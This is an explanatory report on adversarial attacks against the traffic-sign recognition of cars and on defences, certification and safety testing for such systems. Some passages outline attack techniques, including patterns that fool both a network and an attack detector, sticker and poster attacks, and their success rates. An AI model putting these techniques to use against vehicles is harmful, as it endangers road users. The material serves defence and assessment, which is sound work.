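Investigators would find such cases hard to identify. A driver who sees a wrong speed limit on the dashboard for half a minute will probably blame the car, and a poster that resembles an advertisement or a sign that looks worn would raise little suspicion. Manufacturers could find a pattern by comparing errors from many cars at the same place, if the cars store and send the necessary data. Even then, they might not report it, because of the gap in the proposed UN reporting guidance described earlier. A lack of reported attacks would therefore be weak evidence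 that none had occurred.

Someone who wants to cause an accident also has simpler options, such as removing a stop sign or turning it around, which would mislead human drivers too. An adversarial pattern is mainly useful for affecting certain cars while everyone else sees nothing unusual. The pattern must work on the chosen model, and on the rooftop only one of the four cars had a function that any of the patterns could defeat.

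## Which technical defences improve robustness, and what do they cost?

Engineers can train a network to resist attacks, filter or mask its input, or use other parts of the car to check its output. Each measure helps against some attacks, but most have drawbacks, such as more errors on clean signs, slower processing or unnecessary stops. One defence from 2026 has a mathematical proof of robustness for road signs, but the proof covers only 60% of the test images and only attacks that use a single small sticker.

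### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on labelled images. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as one problem inside another, where w stands for the network's weights:

minimise over w the average over all training images of [the maximum of L(w, x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e]

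The maximum is the attacker's problem from the first section, and the minimum is the trainer's response. Nobody can solve either exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates them in a loop:

1. It takes a batch of labelled images.
2. It attacks each image with PGD, the multi-step attack, using the network's current weights.
3. It calculates the loss on the attacked images, with their original labels.
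4. It adjusts the weights to lower that loss and moves on to the next batch.

The program has to generate a new attack each time an image comes up in training, because a pattern that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. The method also depends on PGD finding changes that are close to the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were all similar. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that PGD rarely misses a much worse change.

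Each attack step in adversarial training takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does an ordinary weight update, so training with ten attack steps per update takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks need considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks. A carmaker might therefore need a larger network and a faster chip.

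Robust models can be substantially less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* compared them with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that their clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, compared with the 46% that Mądry and colleagues achieved against their own strongest attack in 2017. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%.

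These losses may not apply to road signs, which vary less than everyday photographs. But if a sign reader's accuracy on unaltered signs fell from 99% to 91%, it would misread nine times as many of them, and a car passes far more unaltered signs than altered ones.

*Robust Alignment* (2026), which aims to reduce this loss, reports a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 than nine earlier methods, measured by the average of the two. A network with 90% clean and 30% robust accuracy has the same average as one with 60% for both. A carmaker is unlikely to consider them equivalent, so it would have to look at the two figures separately.

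Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change used in training, so a team concerned about stickers can replace the faint changes in step 2 with optimised stickers. But *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that usually the most anyone can conclude about an adversarially trained network is that a particular attack failed.

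### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a stronger conclusion by replacing a single answer with a vote. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winning label cannot change if the attacker's change is smaller than the radius R:

R = (s ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness).

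The proof works because a small change to the image only slightly changes the distribution of its noisy copies. Most noisy copies of the altered image could also have come from the original, so the vote cannot change much.

Suppose the noise level is 0.5, and a sign reader labels 90% of the noisy copies "50" and 10% "80". The bell-curve positions are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. In a sign image with 2,700 values, an attacker could shift every value by about 3 of the 255 brightness steps without changing the result. Turning a single black pixel white changes three colour values by 1 each, a total change of 1.73 (the square root of 3). This is larger than R, so the guarantee is of little use against stickers.

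The system estimates p₁ and p₂ from a limited number of copies, so the proof holds with a chosen level of confidence. If 100 copies all get the label "50", the tester can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is above 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 1,000 copies all get that label, the radius rises to 1.23, but the network has to run ten times as often.

More noise also makes the image harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

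### Masking defences against stickers

A sticker leaves most of the image unchanged, so a system can classify what remains if a mask covers the sticker. Because the sticker's location is unknown, PatchCleanser, a defence from 2022, tries masks in many positions. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs.

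Their attacker may place one square patch with any content anywhere in the image, as long as it covers no more than 2.4% of the pixels. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is a patch of 5 by 5. The defence has 36 masks of 9 by 9 pixels, arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it is. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It classifies the image once with each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
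2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds a second mask in every position.
3. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, it returns that answer. If none does, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose a sticker makes the network read a 50 sign as 80. Most masks leave part of the sticker visible, so the majority answer may be 80. With the mask that covers the sticker, the network reads 50, and it still reads 50 wherever the second mask goes. A wrong minority answer cannot stay the same under every second mask, because one of them covers the sticker and the network then reads 50.

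If the network classifies the clean sign correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all, no patch within the size limit can change the defended system's answer for that image. The guarantee does not cover a larger patch, several patches or a different photograph of the same sign. It also assumes that the detector has already found the sign, so it does not protect against a sticker that prevents detection.

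Traffic signs are difficult for PatchCleanser because its masks can hide the number. In one network, a mask at the edge caused errors on about 3% of images, while masks over the centre caused errors on 50–59%. With that network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the networks on images covered by pairs of these masks, placing one near the centre more often than chance would. The table shows the results for their larger network, a ResNet-50, on 2,000 test images.

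| Training | Clean images, no defence | Clean images, with defence | Certified | Adversarial patches, no defence | Adversarial patches, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| With masks | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defence slightly reduced accuracy under attack. Training with masks raised it to 85.7%, but clean accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 99.2% for an undefended, ordinarily trained network. The patches in this test were digital, placed at random locations, and targeted the undefended network. A better attack on the whole defence could lower the 85.7%, though not below the certified 60.0%.

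The defence runs the network 36 times per image if the predictions agree across masks, and up to 666 times if they don't. At 30 frames per second, that is between 1,080 and about 20,000 runs per second for each sign in view. A car could limit the computation by checking only a few frames of each sign.

### Certificates in a moving car

A laboratory tester knows that the test image is clean and what the sign is, but this information is not available to a car on the road. The car could run the 666 checks on the image it receives and compare the results with the network's answer. However, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, proved that this cannot certify a previously certified image once an attack has changed the network's answer. One of the masks covers the sticker and restores the correct answer, which then disagrees with the network's answer for the unmasked image. The defence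 still returns the right label, but the car has no proof that it is right.

MRCert handles clean and altered images differently and uses up to four masks at once. It gave the correct label and a certificate for 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet images when the patch covered about 0.5% of the image. The figure for PatchCURE, an earlier masking defence, was zero. MRCert certified 57.8% of clean images, and PatchCURE certified 63.5%.

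A certificate from MRCert guarantees only that a patch has not changed the label the network would give the clean sign. A network that always confuses two similar signs could therefore receive certificates for its mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues took 34 hours to certify the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set on one consumer graphics card from 2020, or about 2.4 seconds per image. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 33 m in that time. A newer card would have to be far faster to keep up with a camera.

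In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the second round of masking. Their masks overlap so that exactly six cover any possible patch. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the system returns that label. Otherwise it returns the majority label. They report almost no loss of clean accuracy and a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

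A single round can still take more runs, since by the paper's formula this setting needs 1,176 masks, compared with 666 combinations in the traffic-sign experiment. The voting rule also raises a doubt about the guarantee. If the right label appears under a seventh mask that covers only part of the patch, the count is no longer exactly six and a wrong majority could win. The paper's four theorems concern whether the masks cover the patch and do not rule this out. The guarantee should therefore be checked independently before anyone relies on it in a car.

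### Filters and attack detectors

Filters need much less computation because they clean up the image once, before the network sees it. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction merges similar brightness levels, and a median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value among its neighbours. These steps can destroy a faint pattern, but a large sticker mostly survives them.

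A detector tries to recognise that something is wrong with the input. For example, it can compare the network's answers before and after filtering and raise an alarm if they differ. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the calculation:

maximise L(x + d, y) − c × D(x + d)

An attacker can include the detector's suspicion score, D, in the attack's objective, with a weight c that sets how much avoiding an alarm matters. The attacker then searches for a pattern that fools the network and keeps D low. If a filter rounds values and leaves no useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the next step. If the defence resizes the image at random, the attacker can average over many random sizes.

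Testing a detector only with attacks designed for the network without it shows how well the detector works against attackers who don't know about it. Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attackers later broke many of the defences that had seemed to work, and Saxena and colleagues describe this as routine. A carmaker can keep its detector secret, but an attacker can still test patterns on a rented car.

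Masking can also guarantee that a detector catches a successful sticker, provided that at least one mask covers the sticker and the network classifies the sign correctly with that mask in place. The detector raises an alarm if any single mask changes the network's classification. But in Saxena and colleagues' experiment, central masks caused a network with ordinary training to misclassify more than half of the clean signs, so the detector would raise a false alarm on most of the misclassified signs.

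Even a much better detector would mostly raise false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one sign in a million carries an adversarial pattern, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of clean signs. Out of a million signs, it would flag about 10,000 clean ones and probably the altered one. A driver who received every alarm would soon stop paying attention to them.

### LAMDA: training with descriptions of signs

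MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a training method that needs no adversarial examples and adds nothing to the running time. Their method, LAMDA, uses language to teach a sign reader which visible features matter:

1. NVILA, a vision-language model, describes the training images in words, such as a white sign with a red border and the number 50.
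2. OpenCLIP, a text encoder that stays fixed, turns the descriptions and the class names into lists of numbers. Averaging them gives each type of sign one reference list for its description and another for its name.
3. During training, a small additional network converts the sign reader's image features into a list of the same kind. An extra loss pulls this list towards the correct description and away from the others.
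4. Another extra loss encourages the sign reader's scores to reflect how similar the class names are, so "speed limit 80" counts as closer to "speed limit 50" than "no entry" does.

After training, the developer removes the additional network and the reference lists, leaving an ordinary sign reader.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained four types of network on German signs from GTSRB and American signs from the LISA dataset. They used cast shadows, patches of light, and the RP2 stickers from the previous section, all attacks that someone could carry out physically. They prepared the attacks on two fixed research networks, then tested LAMDA and nine other defences on the resulting images. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for a ResNet-18 on German signs.

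| Defence | Clean signs | Light | Shadow | RP2 stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA | +4.0 | +3.6 | +12.5 | +4.4 |
| Label smoothing (training with less certain labels) | +0.2 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −2.7 |
| Training with blur and noise | −3.2 | −7.1 | −12.6 | −6.1 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts in training) | −2.2 | −1.1 | −8.3 | −7.3 |
| JPEG compression | −1.8 | −4.6 | −11.8 | +8.7 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −4.7 |
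| Median filter | −4.8 | −7.5 | −12.8 | −5.8 |
| Random resizing and padding | −22.0 | −8.3 | −29.4 | +0.7 |
| Histogram equalisation (adjusting contrast) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Randomised smoothing | −3.7 | −6.8 | −11.7 | +0.4 |

LAMDA was the only defence that improved accuracy in all 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack, with gains of 1.0 to 13.2 points. Accuracy on unattacked images rose in seven of eight cases and fell by 0.2 points in the other. Another defence did better than LAMDA in 5 of the 24 combinations, including three with stickers on German signs. With one network, bit-depth reduction raised accuracy against those stickers by 9.0 points, compared with 1.9 for LAMDA.

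The improved networks still made many mistakes. With LAMDA, accuracy under attack ranged from 44.7% to 79.4%, depending on the combination. These figures do not show which wrong answers remain. Since the method treats the speed limits 50 and 80 as similar, it could in principle steer some errors towards other speed limits. Such errors may be more dangerous than an absurd answer that the car can reject.

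Two other results should also be read with caution. Randomised smoothing reduced one network's accuracy on clean American signs by 71.8 percentage points, to about 28%. However, MohajerAnsari and colleagues applied it without retraining the network, and Cohen and colleagues designed it for networks that already cope well with noise. All four networks reached 99.99% accuracy on clean German signs with LAMDA, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the experiment.

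The language seems to matter, because when MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced the sign descriptions and names with irrelevant content, the ResNet-18's accuracy under shadow attacks fell by 6.4 points instead of rising by 12.5. Used alone, the two extra losses raised this accuracy by 3.0 and 4.9 points, much less than they did together.

In a small physical test, the group attached two printed bars to a "Speed Limit 35" sign, covering about 19% of its surface. They photographed it from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 m and ran all four networks on the photographs. The ordinary versions were right in 6 of 16 cases and the LAMDA versions in 12. At 30 mph, a car covers 4.58 m in about a third of a second, so the test left out the distances at which a car would normally have to respond. Saxena and colleagues' proof also would not apply to this pattern, because it has two parts and covers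 far more than 2.4%.

The main limitation is that the attacks did not target the defended networks. An attacker with access to a LAMDA network could calculate a pattern for it directly, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues leave that test to future work. They also excluded adversarial training, the most established defence, because their comparison allowed only clean training images. The results therefore don't show whether LAMDA is better than adversarial training.

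### Combining several frames

Other systems in the car can correct some of the remaining errors. A simple check accepts a sign only after the camera has detected it in several frames. Suppose the car gets ten frames, and detections are independent. One attack makes a false sign appear in 10% of frames, and another hides a real sign in 70% of frames.

| Rule | Car accepts the false sign | Car accepts the real sign |
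|---|---|---|
| At least 1 detection in 10 frames | 65% | 97% |
| At least 5 detections in 10 frames | 0.2% | 15% |

The stricter rule almost eliminates the false sign but makes the real one much easier to hide. A car could use different rules for different signs, such as accepting a stop sign sooner than a higher speed limit. The commercial cars that keep a sign in memory until they pass it already prioritise detecting real signs over rejecting false ones.

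Checking more frames helps less if the attack has the same effect in all of them. In Morgulis and colleagues' track test, the signs that fooled the car did so on almost every lap. Pavlitska and colleagues describe putting a translucent film on the camera lens to keep stop signs from being detected. The film travels with the car, so it affects every frame.

### Maps, other sensors and plausibility checks

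A digital map can expose a misread speed limit, but the car needs a rule for resolving disagreements. If the car always follows the lower limit, an altered 50 sign that reads as 80 cannot make it speed up as long as the map has the right limit. The rule also works for a new 60 limit at roadworks that is missing from the map. But it lets an attacker slow the car with a false 5 km/h sign, like the one in the DiffSign experiment, and it keeps the car slow when an outdated map shows a limit lower than the real one.

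A plausibility check could reject a 5 km/h limit on a motorway. It could also flag a speed limit that changes where there is no junction or town boundary, though roadworks cause such changes too. An attacker can avoid these checks by choosing a believable error, such as 60 km/h instead of 80.

Many cars may not use even a map check, judging by the manuals and websites mentioned earlier.

Lidar could at most check the shape of a sign's plate. This might expose a rectangular poster that imitates an octagonal stop sign, but not a sticker on a genuine sign.

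### When one change affects several checks

Two checks are worth much more if they fail for different reasons. The chance that the camera and the map are both wrong is:

P(both wrong) = P(camera wrong) × P(map wrong, given that the camera is wrong)

If the camera and the map are each wrong for 1 sign in 100 and their errors are independent, both are wrong for 1 sign in 10,000. The errors may not be independent if the map learns speed limits from the cameras of passing cars, because an altered sign that stays in place for weeks could enter the map and make both sources wrong in the same way. If the map is wrong in half of the cases where the camera is wrong, both are wrong for 1 sign in 200, or 50 times as often.

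Other forms of redundancy have similar problems. Two cameras behind the same windscreen capture the same sticker. The same pattern may cause errors in two networks trained on similar images, as in a transfer attack. Even different types of sensor can fail from the same cause. If a large board in the road has a picture of a pedestrian on it, the lidar correctly detects a solid object and the camera detects a pedestrian, so each result seems to confirm the other.

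An engineer can look for such failures by listing everything that two checks have in common, including the object in front of them, the training data, the map supplier and the power supply. The useful test is to attack both checks with the same physical change, because testing the camera and the map separately would not reveal that an error caused by an altered sign had spread from one to the other.

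### Fallback to the driver or a safe stop

If the checks disagree and the car cannot determine which is right, it can stop relying on the uncertain result. A driver-assistance system can show no speed limit or prompt the driver to decide. An automated vehicle without an attentive driver has to slow down or stop somewhere safe by itself.

A fallback helps only when the car detects the problem. If the network misreads a speed limit as 80 with high confidence, the fallback will not trigger unless another check flags the error. LAMDA and adversarial training may produce more correct readings, but they do not identify which readings are unreliable. Masking defences and detectors can, but they add computation or false alarms.

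An attacker can also cause a fallback on purpose. If any suspicious sign makes a driverless taxi stop, one poster could block a road. The response should therefore depend on what could go wrong. Cruise control that follows signs could slow the car for a lower limit but ask the driver to confirm a higher one that the map does not support. In the example of the 50 sign that reads as 80, the driver would have to approve the mistake before the car sped up. This requires an occasional button press but not a better network, and it does not prevent unnecessary braking.

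### Signs that a car can verify

Road authorities could also make signs easier for machines to check by adding a code or radio message that contains the speed limit and a digital signature. The authority would create the signature with a secret key and the car would verify it with a public one, so an attacker without the secret key could not forge a valid signature for a false limit.

An attacker could still copy a genuine code from another road, so the signed message would have to include the sign's location and an expiry date. If an attacker covered the code or jammed the radio, the car would have to rely on its camera. The authority would also have to protect its keys and replace or equip many signs, and cars would have to read signs without signatures for many years.

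Two simpler measures, sticker-resistant surfaces and regular inspections, also help human drivers. They would not prevent an attack that uses shadows or a separate poster beside the road.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Protects against | Evidence | Clean-accuracy cost | Running-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Changes like those used in training | Benchmarks with general images | 8–14 points on average | None for a network of the same size; training is much slower |
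| Randomised smoothing | Small total changes, but not stickers | Proof with a chosen confidence | High; clean accuracy of 44–67% on ImageNet | One run per noisy copy |
| Masking, with matching training | One patch covering up to 2.4% of the image | Proof for 60.0% of test signs | 5.5 points | 36–666 runs per image |
| MRCert | One patch, including in images already under attack | Proof and benchmarks with general images | Under 1 point compared with PatchCURE on ImageNet | About 2.4 seconds per image to certify |
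| Input filters | Some stickers and faint patterns | Benchmark with signs; results vary widely | Up to 5 points for fixed filters, 23 for random resizing | Small |
| LAMDA | Shadows, light and stickers prepared on another network | Benchmark with signs and a small photographic test | None in 7 of 8 cases, 0.2 points in the other | None |
| Combining frames | Brief detection errors | Simulated driving | Strict rules can miss real signs | A delay of several frames |
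| Map and plausibility checks | Wrong limits that conflict with the map or road type | Design argument | May reject new or temporary limits | Small, but the map needs updates |
| Other sensors | False or hidden obstacles, but not misread signs | Design argument | Depends on how the car resolves disagreements | Extra hardware and processing |
| Driver or safe stop | Errors that the car notices | Design argument | Unnecessary requests or stops | Time for the driver or car to respond |
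| Digitally signed signs | Forged speed limits | Design argument | None for the camera network | Small for the car; new equipment for roads |

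## How can a general robustness requirement be turned into a test and a safety argument?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness. To test a sign reader against this requirement, someone has to decide which harm to prevent, which conditions and attacks to try, and how many failures to accept. Researchers have published procedures for making these decisions and recording the reasons. In most of these procedures, users must choose the numbers themselves, and in one, a team may omit attacks altogether if it can justify doing so.

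### Choosing what to test

A test needs a list of changes that the system should withstand. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, drew one up for traffic signs. The team came from the company LatticeFlow and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, the same abbreviation as the British standards body). Their list covers image noise, altered pixels, geometric changes such as rotation and blur, and colour changes such as brightness and hue. Each entry has a range, and the team scored a network on each one:

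robustness score = (images classified correctly under every change in the range) ÷ (images classified correctly without changes)

If the range is rotation by up to 15 degrees, one harmful angle is enough for an image to fail. The score therefore measures worst-case performance under natural changes, whereas researchers more often measure the average. Testers cannot try every angle, so the true score may be lower than the measured one.

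Berghoff and colleagues trained two networks on German traffic signs. The larger one was right on 99.0% of ordinary test images and the smaller one on 97.4%. Both scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation, and changes in brightness and hue. When every pixel could change slightly and independently, the smaller network withstood the changes on about half of the images and the larger one on almost none. A buyer who compared only accuracy would therefore have chosen the network that was easier to attack.

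Tests using general image changes also did not reveal some problems specific to signs. Making the whole image brighter or darker did little harm, but both networks became much more fragile when parts of the sign were brightened and others darkened, as happens with reflections. They also did very badly when the team added one ordinary sticker, with no calculated pattern, and varied its position, size and angle.

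Combining changes exposed further errors. When the team moved the sign within the image, 94.7% of images passed, and when it changed the sign's size, 93.0% passed. At least 87.7% (100 − 5.3 − 7.0) must therefore have passed both separate tests. Only 85.5% passed when the team made both changes together, so at least 2.2% of the images passed each separate test but failed the combined one.

The team also looked for patterns in the failures and found weaknesses in direct sunlight and very dark images. Developers can add such images to the training data, define new properties and test again. Berghoff and colleagues expect carmakers' networks to be more robust than theirs, which they trained with few resources. They also expect specialised attacks to lower the scores further, because they tested mostly natural changes.

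Some attacks do not fit a list of image changes. BSI's *Automated driving as an AI application area* describes projecting a traffic sign onto a building or showing one on an electronic billboard. The camera records a clear image of a sign and the network may classify it correctly, so it could pass every image test. The error is that the car treats the displayed sign as a real one, and it can only detect this from the context.

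### Setting a pass mark

Confiance.ai, a French research programme, starts from a requirement with two numbers, the strength of a disturbance and the largest change in behaviour that it may cause. For example, a sign reader might be allowed to lose 3 points of accuracy at blur level 5 (invented numbers). Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, describe the process that follows:

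1. The engineer gathers the inputs for the test, including the task, the type of data and the disturbance.
2. The engineer chooses a suitable tool from the programme's collection, which covers blur, noise and dead pixels as well as attacks such as PGD.
3. The tool disturbs the test images and measures the model's performance on them.
4. The engineer compares the result with the model's performance on undisturbed images.
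5. If the difference is within the limit, the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly too large, the engineer can reduce the disturbance until the model passes. If it is far too large, the engineer stops and reports the result.

Reducing the disturbance can show how much a model withstands, but it does not change the original result. An engineer who reports that the sign reader passes at blur level 4 should also report that it failed at the required level 5. Confiance.ai tried the process on welding inspection, demand forecasting and visual checks in industry. The results are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how well the process worked.

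A German project went further and gave a verdict on a sign reader. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) proposes 50 requirements. The group, from the car supplier ZF, the German BSI and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik, adapted existing safety and security standards to neural networks and stated how strongly it recommends each requirement at each ISO 26262 risk level. For every requirement, the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the procedure, and decides whether the system passes.

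The group tried three of the requirements on a network it had trained on German traffic signs, without the usual altered copies of training images. It chose sign reading from ten driving functions largely because sign reading is simple to test, although the group rated lane keeping and collision avoidance as more relevant to safety.

| Requirement | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error (here, accuracy above 90%) | 79% accuracy in simulated heavy rain; 21% under a PGD attack | Fail in both cases |
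| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Documentation, code and contents of the datasets | Pass |
| Explanations show whether the model decides as intended | Heat maps for 60 images of each sign type | Pass |

The worst-case requirement can be read as covering either rain or an attack, and its 90% limit is only an example. An auditor who tested only rain and set the limit at 75% would have passed a network that is right about 20% of the time under attack.

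The 21% also needs some caution because the attack may have been weaker than its budget of 0.3 suggests. If that budget is a limit per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, each pixel value could change by about 76 on the 0 to 255 scale, nearly ten times the common budget of 8. An undefended network would normally get almost nothing right under such an attack. Alagarswamy and colleagues do not state the type of limit or the number of attack iterations. They consider attacks on physical signs a larger threat and more important to test.

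The heat maps are weak evidence. They showed that the network relied most on the centre of the image, but the sign is usually in the centre in this dataset. The same network then failed under attack, so an explanation that looks sensible cannot replace an attack test.

An audit can also check only whether a test took place. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act's obligations into 48 smaller requirements with 66 checks. The only check for robustness to attacks is whether the provider conducts red teaming. In the paper's example, a system from the truck maker Scania that detects intrusions into a vehicle's internal network, the entry for this check records a test with artificial attacks but no success rate or threshold. A provider could therefore pass even if its red team had defeated the system every time. Buscemi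 and colleagues present their list as a common structure to which sector bodies can add metrics. Similarly, the German agency calls the results of its audit project a first step towards a technical guideline.

### Judging which attacks are realistic

Testing every published attack would be expensive, and some attacks are so difficult that hardly anyone could carry them out. Cybersecurity specialists usually estimate a risk from its likelihood and its impact. Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, propose using an attack's reproducibility and applicability to help estimate its likelihood. Reproducibility is how easily a specialist can make the attack work from the published description and code. Applicability is how well it works under real conditions.

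Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried this in 2023 with GRAPHITE, an attack that calculates the pattern and shape of a sticker for a traffic sign. They used the version that assumes the attacker knows the whole network. They had to write much of the code themselves because the GRAPHITE paper left out details and the published program had technical faults. The GRAPHITE paper reported that the stickers worked in 77.5% of simulated views of a sign. The new version reached 75.4% with the same kinds of view but only 55.0% with a different set, so the attack may depend on the views it was optimised for.

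Less favourable simulated conditions lowered the attack's success rate further. The attack worked 70% of the time in the simplest setting and 23% of the time with a change of perspective. When Hamon and Junklewitz also turned the sticker by 5 degrees, altered its colour and changed the brightness and saturation of the image, the attack worked between 7% and 18% of the time.

Hamon and Junklewitz then printed stickers on ordinary paper and put them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The attack worked fairly well under different lighting, but a small change in camera angle could determine whether it succeeded. They concluded that the effort required would currently lower any threat rating, especially since someone might achieve a similar effect by altering a sign at random.

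That last point lowers the additional risk from calculated patterns, but not the total risk from altered signs. The averages also hide large differences between signs, and an attacker can choose a sign on which the attack works well. A rating can become outdated quickly, because once someone has published reliable code, later attackers don't have to write their own. The DiffSign posters described earlier, which used a different method, fooled two production cars only two years later.

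Feasibility is one of the ratings in the risk assessment that Pavlitska and colleagues proposed in 2026. They combined the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, so that safety and security engineers assess the same system side by side:

1. Both groups describe the system, in this case the camera perception of a car that drives itself at least under certain conditions.
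2. Safety engineers work out how each weakness of the network could cause a malfunction. Security engineers list what they have to protect, such as the sensor data, the network's behaviour and its output.
3. Safety engineers describe the resulting hazards. Security engineers describe threat scenarios, each with an attacker, a method, a weakness and an outcome.
4. Safety engineers rate how severe each hazard is, how often people are exposed to it and whether a driver could control it. Security engineers rate the impact and feasibility of each threat.
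5. Safety engineers convert their ratings into an ASIL, and security engineers convert theirs into a risk level.
6. Safety engineers set safety goals, while security engineers decide whether to reduce, accept or monitor each risk.

In one scenario, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network's output show an empty road. Pavlitska and colleagues rated the impact as high because the car could crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle. They rated the overall risk as high and recommended adversarial training and physical robustness.

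The safety and security analyses can rate the same weakness differently. In this assessment, implausible outputs had a relatively low safety impact but a higher security risk, because an attacker could provoke them deliberately. A company that ran only the safety analysis might give them too little attention.

Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data or a wider group of experts. An assessor who had tried to reproduce GRAPHITE might have rated the sticker's feasibility as low. The resulting safety goal is also still very general, since it only requires perception models to be robust against adversarial manipulation. The assessment gives engineers a reason to test attacks, but they still have to find a metric and a threshold.

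### An assurance case for a driverless train

An assurance case can connect such a goal to evidence. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, build one from a list of known problems with AI, such as wrong labels in the training data. Their method has four steps:

1. A team selects the problems that are relevant to its system.
2. It divides each problem into goals that are specific enough to assess.
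3. It turns each goal into one or more requirements that someone can answer with yes or no.
4. It measures and improves the system until every answer is yes.

Their example is the network on a driverless regional train that marks which pixels in a camera image belong to the track. A suitable score is the number of pixels in both the marked area and the real track, divided by the number in at least one of them. To use invented numbers, if the network marks 900 pixels, the real track has 1,000, and 800 are in both, the score is 800 ÷ 1,100, or 73%.

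For natural robustness, the team lists conditions from the train's operational design domain, including bad weather, difficult light, dust or drops on the lens, and a partly hidden track. The requirement is then:

score on images with condition i ≥ threshold for condition i, for every condition on the list

Because each condition has its own threshold, a good result in fog cannot make up for a poor one in low sun. The team also has to search for unforeseen conditions and set thresholds for those. The thresholds should reflect how likely and how severe each condition is, but Schnitzer and colleagues give no values for them. They caution that the method shows how a team has dealt with known AI problems but does not estimate the probability of harm.

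For attacks, the goal is instead to argue that robustness is not relevant to the train. The team meets the corresponding requirement with a written argument, approved by experts in safety, AI and the field of application, and does not have to attack the network.

### When can a team leave out attacks?

Schnitzer and colleagues leave out attacks on the train for two reasons. The project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of someone creating adversarial examples for it as negligible, and they say even academics question the benefit of testing and strengthening a model against such examples.

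The likelihood could justify the decision if the risk analysis supports it with evidence, but doubt about the benefit of testing cannot. If tests and defences do little good, the train may remain vulnerable, and the team has to reduce the risk in another way or accept it openly. The 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner cited for this doubt introduced stronger attacks for evaluating defences, so it hardly supports a case against testing.

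The most convincing reason for leaving out attacks is that a wrong output cannot cause serious harm. If a car only displays the speed limit, a misread sign doesn't change how the car moves. This argument doesn't depend on predicting what people might do. But it fails if the carmaker later connects the sign reader to the cruise control, so the assurance case has to state which use the argument covers.

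A team can also argue that attackers cannot reach anything the camera sees. This may be true for a vehicle inside a guarded factory. The argument is harder to defend for a regional train in an open environment, which passes bridges, stations and fields, and harder still for a car, because anyone can reach road signs.

Another possible reason is that an attacker has easier ways to cause the same harm, such as putting a heavy object on the track. This reason holds only while those easier ways work. If the train reliably detects objects and stops, an attacker has more reason to try a pattern that the network misinterprets. The absence of known attacks is a weak reason, as explained earlier.

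None of these reasons is enough for cruise control that follows speed limits. Anyone can reach the signs, researchers have fooled production cars, and misreading one changes the car's speed. A carmaker could still argue that other parts of the car prevent a dangerous increase in speed, but it would have to show this in a test with altered signs.

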